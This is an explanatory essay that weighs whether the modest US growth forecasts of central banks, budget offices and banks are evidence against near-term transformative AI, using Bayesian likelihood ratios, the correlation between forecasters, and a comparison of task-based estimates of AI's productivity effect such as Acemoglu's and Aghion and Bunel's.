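# Whether conservative institutional AI forecasts are evidence against near-term transformative AI

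## What the official forecasts say and the two ways to read them

Central banks, budget offices, international bodies and large banks publish forecasts of economic growth. Governments use these forecasts to plan taxes and spending, and central banks use them to help set interest rates. In late 2026, the forecasts for US growth are close to 2 percent a year, near the average of the past five years. A number of people who build or study artificial intelligence expect AI to outperform people at most cognitive work within a few years, and some of them expect it to change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No major institution forecasts such a change. This may be evidence against near-term transformative AI, since these institutions employ many of the people who know most about growth. But it may be very weak evidence if the institutions would have published similar forecasts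 regardless of what AI was about to do.

### Growth rates and the terms around them

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth forecasts nearly always concern real GDP, which is adjusted for rising prices. Economists give changes in a growth rate in percentage points, so a rise from 2 percent to 2.5 percent is half a percentage point, even though the growth rate is a quarter higher.

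Growth compounds, so modest differences in the yearly rate become large over time. At a yearly rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2 percent growth, a little under 18 years at 4 percent, and about two years and eight months at 30 percent. After a decade, an economy growing at 2 percent is 22 percent larger, one growing at 4 percent is 48 percent larger, and one growing at 30 percent is almost fourteen times its original size.

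Economists call growth explosive when it is far faster than anything in recent history. The usual benchmark is about ten times the recent rate of world growth, or roughly 30 percent a year. Some writers use a lower threshold of 10 or 15 percent.

An economy can grow because more people work, because they have more machines and buildings to work with, or because they find ways to get more out of the same labour and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, measures the third source of growth and is economists' standard gauge of technological progress. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, also rises when firms buy more equipment. Many estimates of AI's effect use one of these two measures instead of GDP, so two studies with different headline numbers may agree.

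A baseline forecast is the single central path that an institution publishes. Some institutions also publish alternative scenarios, such as a jump in oil prices or a recession, but newspapers report the baseline, and other forecasters compare it with their own.

### The baselines

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, March 2026) compares nine baseline forecasts of US economic growth for 2025–2029. Eight of them average between 1.9 and 2.1 percent a year. They come from the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Goldman Sachs, Deloitte, the Conference Board (a business research group), and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (a poll of economists outside government). The ninth, from the White House's Office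 of Management and Budget, averages 2.8 percent. Even that is not unusual for the United States, where growth averaged about 4.1 percent from 1951 to 1973.

The eight agree slightly more closely than the raw forecasts do. Some of the nine series describe actual output and others potential output, which is what the economy can sustain at normal levels of employment. Some series also didn't cover every year to 2029, so Karger and colleagues filled the gaps. For example, they used the Federal Reserve's estimate of longer-run growth as its forecast for 2029. These choices could shift an average by a tenth or two of a percentage point, which is very small compared with the gap between the forecasts and 30 percent.

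Forecast growth is lower in later years. Only two of the institutional forecasts reach the late 2040s, and they project growth of 1.3 and 1.6 percent. But the CBO expects technology to improve slightly faster by then, with TFP growth rising from an average of 0.82 percent a year in 2025–2029 to 1.1 percent in the second half of the 2040s. TFP growth averaged just under 1 percent in the five years to 2025.

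Several institutions have since revised their near-term figures. The Federal Reserve's September 2026 projections are slightly higher than June's, according to the Thai news report *เฟดเพิ่มคาดการณ์ GDP สหรัฐ สู่ระดับ 2.3% ปีนี้* (RYT9, 2026). Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) covers the IMF's latest outlook. At the end of 2025, the OECD (2025) expected American growth of 1.7 percent in 2026 and 1.9 percent in 2027. Its later forecast, reported in Newsquawk's *OECD projects global growth will slow to 2.8% in 2026*, raised the 2026 figure and lowered the 2027 one. The CBO forecast among the nine already dates from 2026.

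| Forecast of US real GDP growth, percent | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, September 2026 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| IMF, October 2026 | 2.3 | 2.3 | | | |
| OECD, 2026 | 2.0 | 1.8 | | | |

The Federal Reserve's longer-run growth projection is meant to describe the economy once temporary shocks have faded. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Longer Run FOMC Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) lists it at 1.8 percent in every round of projections from December 2024 to December 2025. It is now 2.0 percent. The increase is noticeable for a number that had not moved in a year, but it is only two tenths of a point, which shortens the implied doubling time from 39 years to 35.

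Much of the revision to the forecasts during 2026 has been about oil and war in the Middle East. AI figures in them mainly as a source of spending. Fortune reports that the IMF thinks the AI boom is offsetting some of the damage from high energy prices, and that its forecast assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate.

### What institutions and AI companies expect AI to add

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, October 2026), the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, treats AI as a short-run boost to demand, as companies build data centres and the countries that supply the hardware benefit. The larger gain would come later, when businesses learn to produce more with AI, and she puts it at "on the order of half a percentage point annually" over the next decade. If world growth would otherwise have been 3.1 percent, an extra half point would cut the time the world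 economy takes to double from about 23 years to about 20. After ten years, output would be about 5 percent higher than without AI, which is a large gain but far short of an industrial revolution in a decade.

Half a point is well within the range of other published estimates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), compares fourteen of them, and twelve put AI's addition to yearly growth between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. IMF researchers estimated 0.2 points for Europe, a study for the European Central Bank 0.29 for the euro area, OECD researchers 0.4 to 1.3 for the countries most exposed to AI, and Goldman Sachs 1.5. Most of these estimates are based on how much work AI can affect and how much it saves on that work. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks,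 instead assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points a year and calculated the effect on output, which gave them a higher figure of 2.5 points.

The two remaining estimates, 18 and 30 points, come from models in which AI eventually automates most or all work. The next highest estimate is 2.8. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18 percent growth by assuming full automation within twenty years. The 30 percent figure comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, run on its default settings. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect American growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. So even the highest figures in the list are not straightforward predictions, and the institutions are not the cautious end of a continuous range of opinion.

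The heads of AI companies make bolder predictions than the institutions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, which would double output every five to seven years. This is at least five times what the institutions forecast for the United States, but only a third to a half of the usual benchmark for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's suggestion that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, and the view of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear while society grows richer than ever. Neither prediction can be converted into a growth rate, because output may rise slowly even as machines take over a lot of work if the people who lose their jobs produce nothing afterwards. Both men lead companies that raise money on AI's promise, which is a reason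 to discount their predictions, though they know more than most forecasters about the systems now in development.

### Informed disbelief

On the informed-disbelief reading, the institutions leave out explosive growth because their experts have considered it and think it unlikely.

A defender of this reading would say that these institutions are well aware of AI. They have published estimates of its effect, and their leaders talk about it often. Georgieva expects investment in AI to exceed what earlier generations put into the railways, the electricity grid and the internet. She has called its effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami, but a tsunami nonetheless". If she still arrives at half a point a year, the defender would argue, it is because of her view of how quickly economies change.

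Several reasons support that view. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to show up in productivity, because firms had to reorganise around them. Data centres need chips and power, which take years to supply. Populations are ageing. Economists gave much the same reasons when Karger and colleagues asked why impressive AI might bring only modest growth. The defender would add that growth in the United States has stayed within a narrow band through several technologies that people at the time thought would upend everything, so a forecaster ought to demand a lot of evidence before predicting growth ten times as high.

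A central bank that failed to foresee output doubling every three years would set interest rates badly wrong, and a budget office that made the same mistake would misjudge tax revenue by trillions of dollars. According to this argument, if there were a good case for explosive growth, the forecasters at these institutions would have both the training and the motive to find it.

### Convention

According to the convention reading, institutions leave explosive growth out of their forecasts because their methods and customs have no place for it. People who hold this view can still think the experts are competent, but they consider a published baseline poor evidence of what those experts think about an unusual future.

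In the table, the Federal Reserve projects growth of 2.4 percent in 2027, 2.2 percent in 2028 and 2.1 percent in 2029, approaching a longer-run rate of 2.0 percent. A defender of the convention reading would attribute this to a habit of returning every forecast to normal after a couple of years, and would doubt that the 2029 figure reflects anyone's opinion about AI in that year. The figures are also medians of individual officials' projections, so they would hardly have moved if four out of eighteen officials had projected 30 percent.

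A single central path leaves out even more. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 90 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth. Her average expectation is 4.8 percent, but the most likely outcome is 2 percent. If her institution publishes the most likely outcome, her baseline will be identical to that of a colleague who thinks explosive growth is impossible, even though someone who gives it a 10 percent chance is quite alarmed by most people's standards.

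The same defender would also give little weight to the estimates of AI's contribution. An economist who multiplies the tasks that current systems can do by the savings firms have seen so far will get a modest answer even if much better systems are a year away. The IMF's forecast assumes that AI demand will moderate, so it would be odd to treat the modest growth it predicts as an independent finding. On this reading, an institution would publish about the same forecast whether explosive growth was four years away or AI had stalled.

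### Where both may hold, and what "near" refers to

Both readings can be true. An economist at the IMF may have thought hard about explosive growth and rejected it, but if the procedure for producing the baseline would have returned 2.3 percent regardless, the baseline is not evidence of her disbelief. The balance between the two readings may also differ from one number to another. Georgieva's half point over a decade is a judgement about AI, so it is some evidence of what she believes. The IMF's figure for American growth in 2027 depends on oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and many other things, so it is little evidence of a considered opinion on AI.

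The claim "transformative AI is near" also has two meanings. Strictly, transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But people often use the phrase for highly capable AI, meaning systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, whatever their effect on the economy so far. Such systems could come earlier. Someone can accept every number in the table and still believe that highly capable AI will exist by 2029, if they also believe that growth will take another fifteen years to respond or will never become explosive.

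A growth forecast is therefore most directly about whether growth will explode within the years it covers. It is evidence about when highly capable AI will arrive only if we assume that such AI would quickly and visibly raise growth. Many of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues do not assume this. On average, those surveyed gave a 61 percent probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their median growth forecast was still 2.5 percent.

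## When a forecast counts as evidence: the probability theory

The institutions' forecasts count against near-term transformative AI only if the institutions would be less likely to publish them if it were near than if it were not. The less likely they would be, the stronger the evidence, and probability theory can express that strength as a number.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Let T be the claim that transformative AI is near, meaning it will arrive within about five years, and let F be the observation that the major institutions forecast ordinary growth. P(T) is the probability someone gives to T before considering the forecasts, and P(T|F) is the probability they should give it afterwards. P(F|T) is the probability that the institutions would forecast ordinary growth if T were true, and P(F|not T) is the probability that they would if T were false.

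The probability that T and F are both true equals P(T) × P(F|T). It also equals P(F) × P(T|F), since the order of the two claims makes no difference. Therefore P(T|F) = P(T) × P(F|T) / P(F). The same reasoning gives a matching equation for not T, and dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(F):

P(T|F) / P(not T|F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F|T) / P(F|not T)]

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The first bracket is the odds on T before the forecasts. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the forecasts if T is true divided by their probability if T is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of one half halves them. The probability of T is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

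The formula has no separate term for the forecasters' expertise. Expertise matters because good forecasters would be more likely to see T coming and change their forecasts, which lowers P(F|T). If something stops them from changing what they publish, their expertise does not help a reader who sees only the published number.

### An example starting from 30 percent

Suppose someone gives T a probability of 30 percent, or odds of about 0.43. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

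On the informed-disbelief reading, the institutions' experts would have had a fair chance of recognising T if it were true. If that chance is even, P(F|T) is 0.50. If T is false, they would almost certainly forecast ordinary growth, so P(F|not T) is 0.98, which leaves 2 percent for false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.98, or about 0.51. The odds of T fall to 0.22, and its probability falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

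If the forecasts reflect convention, institutions would publish nearly the same thing whether or not transformative AI is near. If P(F|T) is 0.95 and P(F|not T) is 0.99, the likelihood ratio is 0.96 and the probability of T falls only to about 29 percent.

Someone who finds the two readings equally plausible can average the likelihoods. F then has a probability of 0.725 if T is true and 0.985 if T is false, which gives a ratio of 0.74 and a final probability of about 24 percent for T. She should also raise her weight on the convention reading from 50 percent to about 54 percent, because before she saw the forecasts, F had a probability of 84 percent on the first set of numbers and 98 percent on the second.

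The forecasts are weaker evidence against the arrival of highly capable AI, which could exist for years before growth responds. Suppose she gives 30 percent to highly capable AI within five years, but thinks growth would stay ordinary over the forecast period in two thirds of the cases where it arrives. In those cases F is about as likely as it would be without such AI. Even if the institutions had a 50 percent chance of foreseeing the faster growth in the remaining third, P(F|T) for this weaker claim would be 0.82, and her probability would fall only to about 26 percent. Within that 26 percent, the share of cases with a slow economic response rises from 67 to 80 percent. She therefore learns more from the forecasts about how fast the economy would respond than about whether the AI will exist.

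### When a missing forecast is informative

The evidence here is the absence of any forecast of explosive growth from a major institution. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong if taken literally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the proof in a passage quoted by the economics site Econlib. Before someone looks for a sign that a claim is true, the claim's probability is a weighted average of what it would be if they found the sign and what it would be if they didn't. If finding the sign would raise the probability, not finding it must lower it.

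In the informed-disbelief example, the institutions had a 16 percent chance of forecasting explosive growth, and such a forecast would have raised the probability of T from 30 to 91 percent. Its absence therefore lowers the probability of T by 12 percentage points. In the convention example, the chance of an explosive forecast was only about 2 percent, so its absence lowers the probability by less than one point. Yudkowsky's example is gaps in the fossil record. Fossils rarely form, so the lack of a particular fossil is very weak evidence that the animal never lived.

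To publish an explosive baseline, the institution's staff would have had to examine the case for T, find it convincing, and put their conclusion into the published number. Suppose that, if T is true, the chances of these steps are 80, 70 and 90 percent, each assuming that the earlier ones happened. The chance of all three is then about 50 percent, which leaves P(F|T) at about 0.50. If the chance of the last step is 10 percent instead, P(F|T) rises to 0.94, close to the figure in the convention example. The economists are equally attentive and open-minded in both cases, so evidence of their ability cannot show which set of chances is right.

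A low P(F|T) is also not enough to show that T is improbable. Even if forecasts of 2 percent growth would be very surprising if transformative AI were near, the existence of such forecasts does not show that it is probably not near. The philosopher Elliott Sober explains why this form of argument fails in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* (2002). If a hypothesis rules out an observation entirely, the observation refutes it. But if the hypothesis only makes the observation improbable, the hypothesis may still be probable, because its rivals may make the observation just as improbable. For example, any particular person is very unlikely to win a fair lottery, but that person's win is not enough to show that the lottery was unfair.

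For Sober, evidence favours one hypothesis over another, so both likelihoods are needed. This matters most when the observation is very specific. Suppose the chance that the forecasts would fall in the narrow band we see was 3 percent if T is true and 6 percent if it is false. The ratio is one half, so a 30 percent probability for T falls to about 18 percent, much as in the informed-disbelief example. Someone who looked only at the 3 percent would think the evidence against T was much stronger than it is.

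### How much nine forecasts are worth

Eight of the nine baselines that Karger and colleagues compared are almost identical, which looks like strong corroboration. If each forecast on its own had the likelihood ratio of 0.51 from the first example, and we could multiply the nine ratios, the combined ratio would be about 0.002. The probability of T would then fall from 30 percent to about 0.1 percent.

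That multiplication is valid only if the forecasts are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether T is true, one institution's forecast doesn't help us predict another's. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how much agreement among experts should count when a layperson has to choose between experts who disagree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even though each is as reliable as the guru.

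Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio. Applied to two forecasts of ordinary growth, F1 and F2, it gives:

[P(F1|T) / P(F1|not T)] × [P(F2|F1 and T) / P(F2|F1 and not T)]

The second bracket measures what the second forecast adds. If the second institution always copies the first, both terms in the bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and drops out. The bracket also equals 1 if the second institution follows the first 80 percent of the time whether or not T is true. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". The second forecast adds something only if the second institution would be less likely to agree with the first when T is true than when it is false.

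A second institution's forecast could add evidence to the first in two ways. The institution could reach its forecast by a separate route, as a central bank would if it built its own model of AI and growth. Or it could start from the first institution's reasoning but check that reasoning carefully enough that it might have rejected it. A central bank would do this if it took the consensus figure and searched seriously for reasons to abandon it.

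The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we may assume experts are independent until we have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often share influences, even when neither has influenced the other. A whole discipline can also share a bias, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge how strongly its agreement supports a claim. Economic forecasters fit this description fairly well, since they read each other's work and use many of the same inputs.

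Zach Barnett, another philosopher, proposes a simpler test, which is whether we should have expected, before the experts spoke, that they would agree. If we could have been certain they would, their shared belief is no more evidence than one expert's belief alone. Few people who follow economic forecasts would have been surprised that the next institution also put US growth close to 2 percent.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that its formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion does add something if she compared several gurus and chose the one with the best record, because her choice is then evidence about the guru. Similarly, a budget office may use a standard forecasting method because its staff tested the alternatives. But they will have tested them on ordinary decades,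 so their choice is better evidence about next year's growth than about an event with no precedent.

Statisticians have a formula for how much dependent sources are worth. Take n forecasters whose errors are equally large on average, and let r be the correlation between any two of them, where 0 means their errors are unrelated and 1 means they always miss together. If a single forecaster's error has variance v, the error of their average has variance v × (1 + (n−1)r) / n. The average of m independent forecasters would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives

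m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

as the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. With nine forecasts and a correlation of 0.9, m is 9 / 8.2, or about 1.1. Adding more institutions would hardly help, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 1.11.

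A correlation of 0.9 is realistic for economics. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), cite correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 between experts in economic modelling. They also show that experts can agree closely without copying each other. Suppose one forecaster relies entirely on employment and another entirely on business investment. If the two indicators have a correlation of 0.8, the forecasts will too, provided that neither forecaster adds random error. Forecasters with different views about what drives growth may still agree because their indicators rise and fall together.

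*On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) provides more direct evidence from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, covering 1968 to 2023. It estimates correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between forecasters' errors on American growth, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts reduced the typical squared error by only 13 to 16 percent compared with a single forecast, and averaging fifteen reduced it by only two or three percentage points more. At the correlations for growth, nine forecasts are about as informative as 1.2 independent ones.

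These estimates cover forecasts one to four quarters ahead, so they do not directly measure agreement about 2029. Nor do they measure how much forecasters copy each other, since errors also move together when a recession or a pandemic surprises everyone at once. If transformative AI would surprise forecasters in the same way, they would all miss it together, and their agreement beforehand would be very weak evidence against it.

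The formula also assumes that errors average out to zero over time. If every institution is biased in the same direction, averaging their forecasts does not remove the bias. The figure of 1.1 describes the precision of an average, so applying it to the likelihood ratio is only a rough approximation. Counting the nine forecasts as 1.1 independent observations, each with a ratio of 0.51, lowers the probability of T from 30 percent to about 17 percent, compared with 18 percent if they count as a single observation.

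### What a median leaves out

How much a single central path leaves out depends on whether it is a median or a mean. Growth is as likely to exceed the median as to fall short of it, while the mean weights each possible growth rate by its probability. For most growth forecasts the two are nearly the same, because good and bad surprises roughly balance, but they diverge when there is a small chance of an enormous change in growth.

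Suppose an economist sees a 10 percent chance of 20 percent growth and otherwise expects 2 percent. Her median is 2 percent, and her mean is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2, or 3.8 percent. She has good reasons to publish the median. If she publishes 3.8 percent, she will be wrong whatever happens, and nine times out of ten 1.8 points too high. Her average error, ignoring direction, would be 3.2 points, compared with 1.8 if she publishes 2 percent. She would do better with the mean only if her score counted large errors much more heavily than small ones, as squared error does.

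The median stays at 2 percent until the chance of 20 percent growth reaches 50 percent. At a 40 percent chance, the mean is 9.2 percent but the median is still 2 percent. An institution could therefore assign T a substantial probability and still publish F.

This can make the published forecast uninformative even when the opinion behind it is well informed. An institution might give explosive growth a 40 percent chance if T were true, because its staff would have noticed many of the signs, and 5 percent if T were false. A reader who saw those probabilities would learn a lot about T. But if the institution publishes a median growth forecast of 2 percent in both cases, the likelihood ratio of that forecast is 1.

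The same figure would be strong evidence if it were a mean. If ordinary growth is 2 percent and explosive growth is 20 percent, even a 1 percent chance of explosive growth adds 0.18 percentage points to the mean. A mean of 2.2 percent or less would therefore imply a chance of at most about 1 percent, unless the forecaster also saw an offsetting risk of disaster. So to interpret a baseline, we need to know which kind of average it is.

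Unlike a published baseline, a survey can show whether a modest median forecast conceals an expectation of explosive growth in an unlikely scenario. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave an average probability of 14 percent to rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An economist who expected 30 percent growth in that scenario and 2.5 percent otherwise would have a median of 2.5 percent, the same as the survey's, and a mean of about 6.4 percent. But when asked separately about growth in the rapid scenario, the economists typically answered only a few percent. Their modest median was therefore not concealing an expectation of explosive growth, which is a point in favour of informed disbelief.

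A range doesn't always reveal the tail either. Karger and colleagues asked the economists for 10th and 90th percentiles as well as the median. For growth to 2030, without any assumption about AI, the pooled answers had a 10th percentile of 0.7 percent and a 90th of 4.6 percent. That range is far wider than the gap between the institutions' baselines. Yet 10 percent of the pooled probability lies above 4.6 percent, and we cannot tell from the range alone whether that tenth is mostly 5 percent growth or includes some chance of 30 percent growth.

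### The objection that the probabilities are guesses

There have been no past AI transformations, so there is no record of what institutions forecast just before one. A critic could say that the figures of 0.50 and 0.95 are made up, and that Bayes' rule only makes a prejudice look like a calculation. Someone who distrusts economists will choose 0.95, someone who admires them will choose 0.50, and each will reach roughly the conclusion they wanted.

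The critic is right that no one can learn what to believe about T from the example, but some of its inputs are more certain than others. If T is false, AI may stall, improve steadily, or transform the economy decades from now, and in each case the institutions would very probably forecast ordinary growth today. Lowering P(F|not T) from 0.98 to 0.90 in the first example raises the final probability of T only from 18 to 19 percent. The disagreement is nearly all about P(F|T). The table shows the final probability of T for a range of values, with P(F|not T) held at 0.98.

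| P(F\|T) | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 25% | 53% |
| 0.50 | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 4% | 13% |

Any view of how much the forecasts should change a person's mind implies an estimate of P(F|T), even if the person never states one. Anyone who thinks they should take a person from 30 percent to below 5 must put P(F|T) at about 0.12 or less. That means believing that if transformative AI were near, there would be at least an 88 percent chance that the institutions' baselines would already show it. A baseline that is a median would show it only if the institution thought explosive growth more likely than not. That is a lot to expect of forecasters several years before an unprecedented event. Anyone who thinks the forecasts are worth nothing must believe that the institutions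 would be equally likely to publish them whether or not transformative AI were near, which leaves no chance that their economists would notice signs of it and change the forecasts.

The starting probability also has to be what a person would believe without the forecasts. Many people who give T a 30 percent probability know that most economists expect ordinary growth, and some have already lowered their estimate because of it. If they then apply the likelihood ratio, they count the same evidence twice.

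## What the institutions put into their estimates

The forecasts' value as evidence about AI depends on their inputs, many of which economists publish. Some inputs describe what AI systems could do in 2023. Others reflect an economist's opinion about the next ten years, and these are better evidence of whether she expects transformative AI.

Estimates of how much AI will add to growth are the best place to start, because they contain far more explicit assumptions about AI than baseline forecasts do.

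### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Most of the modest estimates come from one task-based formula or a close variant. The formula multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI affects by the average cost saving on that work. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. According to the theorem, when a task becomes cheaper, the economy's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the saving on that task times the task's share of total costs. If a task makes up 2 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2 percent. This approximation works better for small changes than for large ones.

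In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) used the formula to estimate how much AI could raise American TFP over ten years. Eloundou and colleagues had rated how much of each task AI could perform, with help from the language model GPT-4. Acemoglu took these ratings, weighted each occupation by its share of national wages, and concluded that AI could affect 20 percent of US labour tasks.

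AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than it saves. To account for this, Acemoglu used a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues. They estimated that AI could profitably perform 23 percent of the vision tasks it was capable of. Acemoglu applied that percentage to all exposed tasks, which left 4.6 percent of the economy's work.

He then averaged the results of two experimental studies to get a labour-cost saving of 27 percent. Wages are only part of a firm's costs, so he multiplied this by labour's share of value added in the affected industries, about 53.5 percent, to get an overall saving of 14.4 percent. The full calculation is:

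TFP gain = 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66 percent in total after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. An earlier draft had 0.71 percent, which many people still quote. Raising labour's share from 53.5 to 57 percent would close this small gap.

Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain rises to about 0.9 percent if he uses the larger savings found in another experiment, or if he assumes that the price of AI chips falls further. Firms would also invest more in response to AI, so GDP would rise by more than TFP, by between 0.93 and 1.56 percent depending on how much more they invest. But he thinks 0.66 percent is probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure of success. If at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy, and AI saves only a quarter as much on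 the rest, the average saving falls by about a fifth, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53 percent.

### The same inputs in other estimates

Other economists used Acemoglu's formula, and some also used his numbers. According to Cunningham, the IMF researchers who studied Europe assumed that AI could affect 19.9 percent of work, that firms would adopt it for 23 percent of that work, and that it would save 27 percent of labour costs. They estimated a productivity gain of about 1 percent over five years. Their yearly figure is higher than Acemoglu's partly because the period is shorter. His 0.66 percent would come to 0.13 points a year if it arrived in five years.

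The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a fiscal policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also used the 23 percent figure. It assumed wider exposure, at about 40 percent of GDP, and a labour-cost saving that grows from 25 to 40 percent over several decades. It estimates that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075. AI's contribution to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032 and then fades, because the model treats AI as an improvement that firms gradually absorb, after which output is higher but growth returns to normal. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) notes that most studies of the United States also assume a one-time gain, spread over about a decade.

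Economists working on the European Central Bank's estimate kept Acemoglu's framework but measured exposure themselves, using GPT-4 to rate 16,937 tasks in 220 occupations. They estimated a TFP gain of 3.5 percent over ten years, or 2.9 percent after allowing for how well prepared each country was to use AI. The euro area's TFP had been growing by only 0.5 percent a year, so an extra 0.29 points a year would be a large improvement.

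OECD researchers did more to model how gains in one industry affect the others. They assumed a 30 percent saving on tasks that use AI and combined it with estimates of each industry's exposure and adoption. If AI makes legal and accounting work cheaper, every industry that buys those services benefits, which increases the total gain. But as the fastest-improving industries become cheaper, they may also shrink as a share of spending, giving slower industries more weight in the average, an effect known as Baumol's growth disease. After accounting for both effects, the researchers estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth. This is several times Acemoglu's estimate, though it still starts from savings on individual tasks.

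Goldman Sachs went through more than 900 occupations and assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-level scale of difficulty. It left out outdoor and physical jobs. Its estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year is for the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI, not for any particular decade. It also noted that past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthroughs behind them.

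The Bank for International Settlements took its assumption of 1.5 points from Goldman Sachs and a 2023 paper by the economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. The Bank's model is useful for showing how a given productivity gain would spread through the economy, and it puts GDP almost 30 percent higher after a decade. But it provides no separate evidence about the size of that gain.

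Three of the estimates are less independent than they look because they rely on the same 23 percent, which comes from a single study of computer vision. A language model that a firm can rent and use for many jobs may have very different costs from a system that inspects images. If 23 percent is too low, all three estimates are too low.

### How Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and found a TFP gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs with his. They assumed that AI could affect 60 percent of work instead of 20, that half of this would be profitable instead of 23 percent, and that the labour-cost saving would be 40 percent instead of 27. Their labour share was also slightly higher. None of these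 inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but they multiply:

3.0 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 1.07 ≈ 10

The comparison also includes a 2026 paper by Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues, hosted on Anthropic's website. They used a similar formula for three scenarios running to 2030. In the most extreme, AI affects half of all work, firms use it in 60 percent of the cases where they could, and it cuts costs in those cases by about 55 percent. Annual TFP growth in that scenario rises by 2.1 percentage points.

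| Estimate | Work AI can affect | Share of that work where firms use AI | Cost saving on it | Addition to yearly productivity growth, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | 40% | 23% | 25%, rising to 40% | 0.15 |
| IMF researchers, Europe | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.2 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Korinek, Jones and colleagues, extreme scenario | 50% | 60% | 55% | 2.1 |

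Reasonable disagreement about the inputs can therefore change the estimate by a factor of ten or even thirty. Acemoglu calls his calculation illustrative and stresses how uncertain the inputs are. Other inputs can produce noticeably faster growth, but even the highest estimate in the table would bring American growth to only a little over 4 percent a year, roughly the average from 1951 to 1973.

### What the formula cannot show

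Acemoglu's version of the formula gives its largest result if AI affects all work, every use of it is profitable, and it reduces labour costs to nothing. The TFP gain is then 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.535, or 53.5 percent, which is 4.4 percent a year over ten years. Extra investment would raise output further, but even the strongest investment response in his paper would leave growth far below 30 percent. So an economist who uses this formula over ten years will not forecast explosive growth, whatever she believes about AI.

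The limit arises because the formula measures only the saving from doing the economy's existing work more cheaply, which can't exceed what that work costs now. Arguments for explosive growth depend instead on AI speeding up research, including research on AI itself, or on machines replacing workers so completely that the economy could expand its workforce by building more of them. Korinek's own results depend heavily on the choice of model. His 2024 model with Suh, in which machines eventually take over all work, produced growth of 18 percent a year, while his extreme scenario for the years to 2030, in which AI affects only half of all work, adds about 2 points.

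Cunningham argues in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025) that most academic forecasts assume AI's capabilities won't grow. He thinks the forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel effectively extrapolate from what AI can already do. Korinek and Suh's model and Epoch AI's GATE were the only concrete economic forecasts he knew of that allow for AI that can do nearly everything people can.

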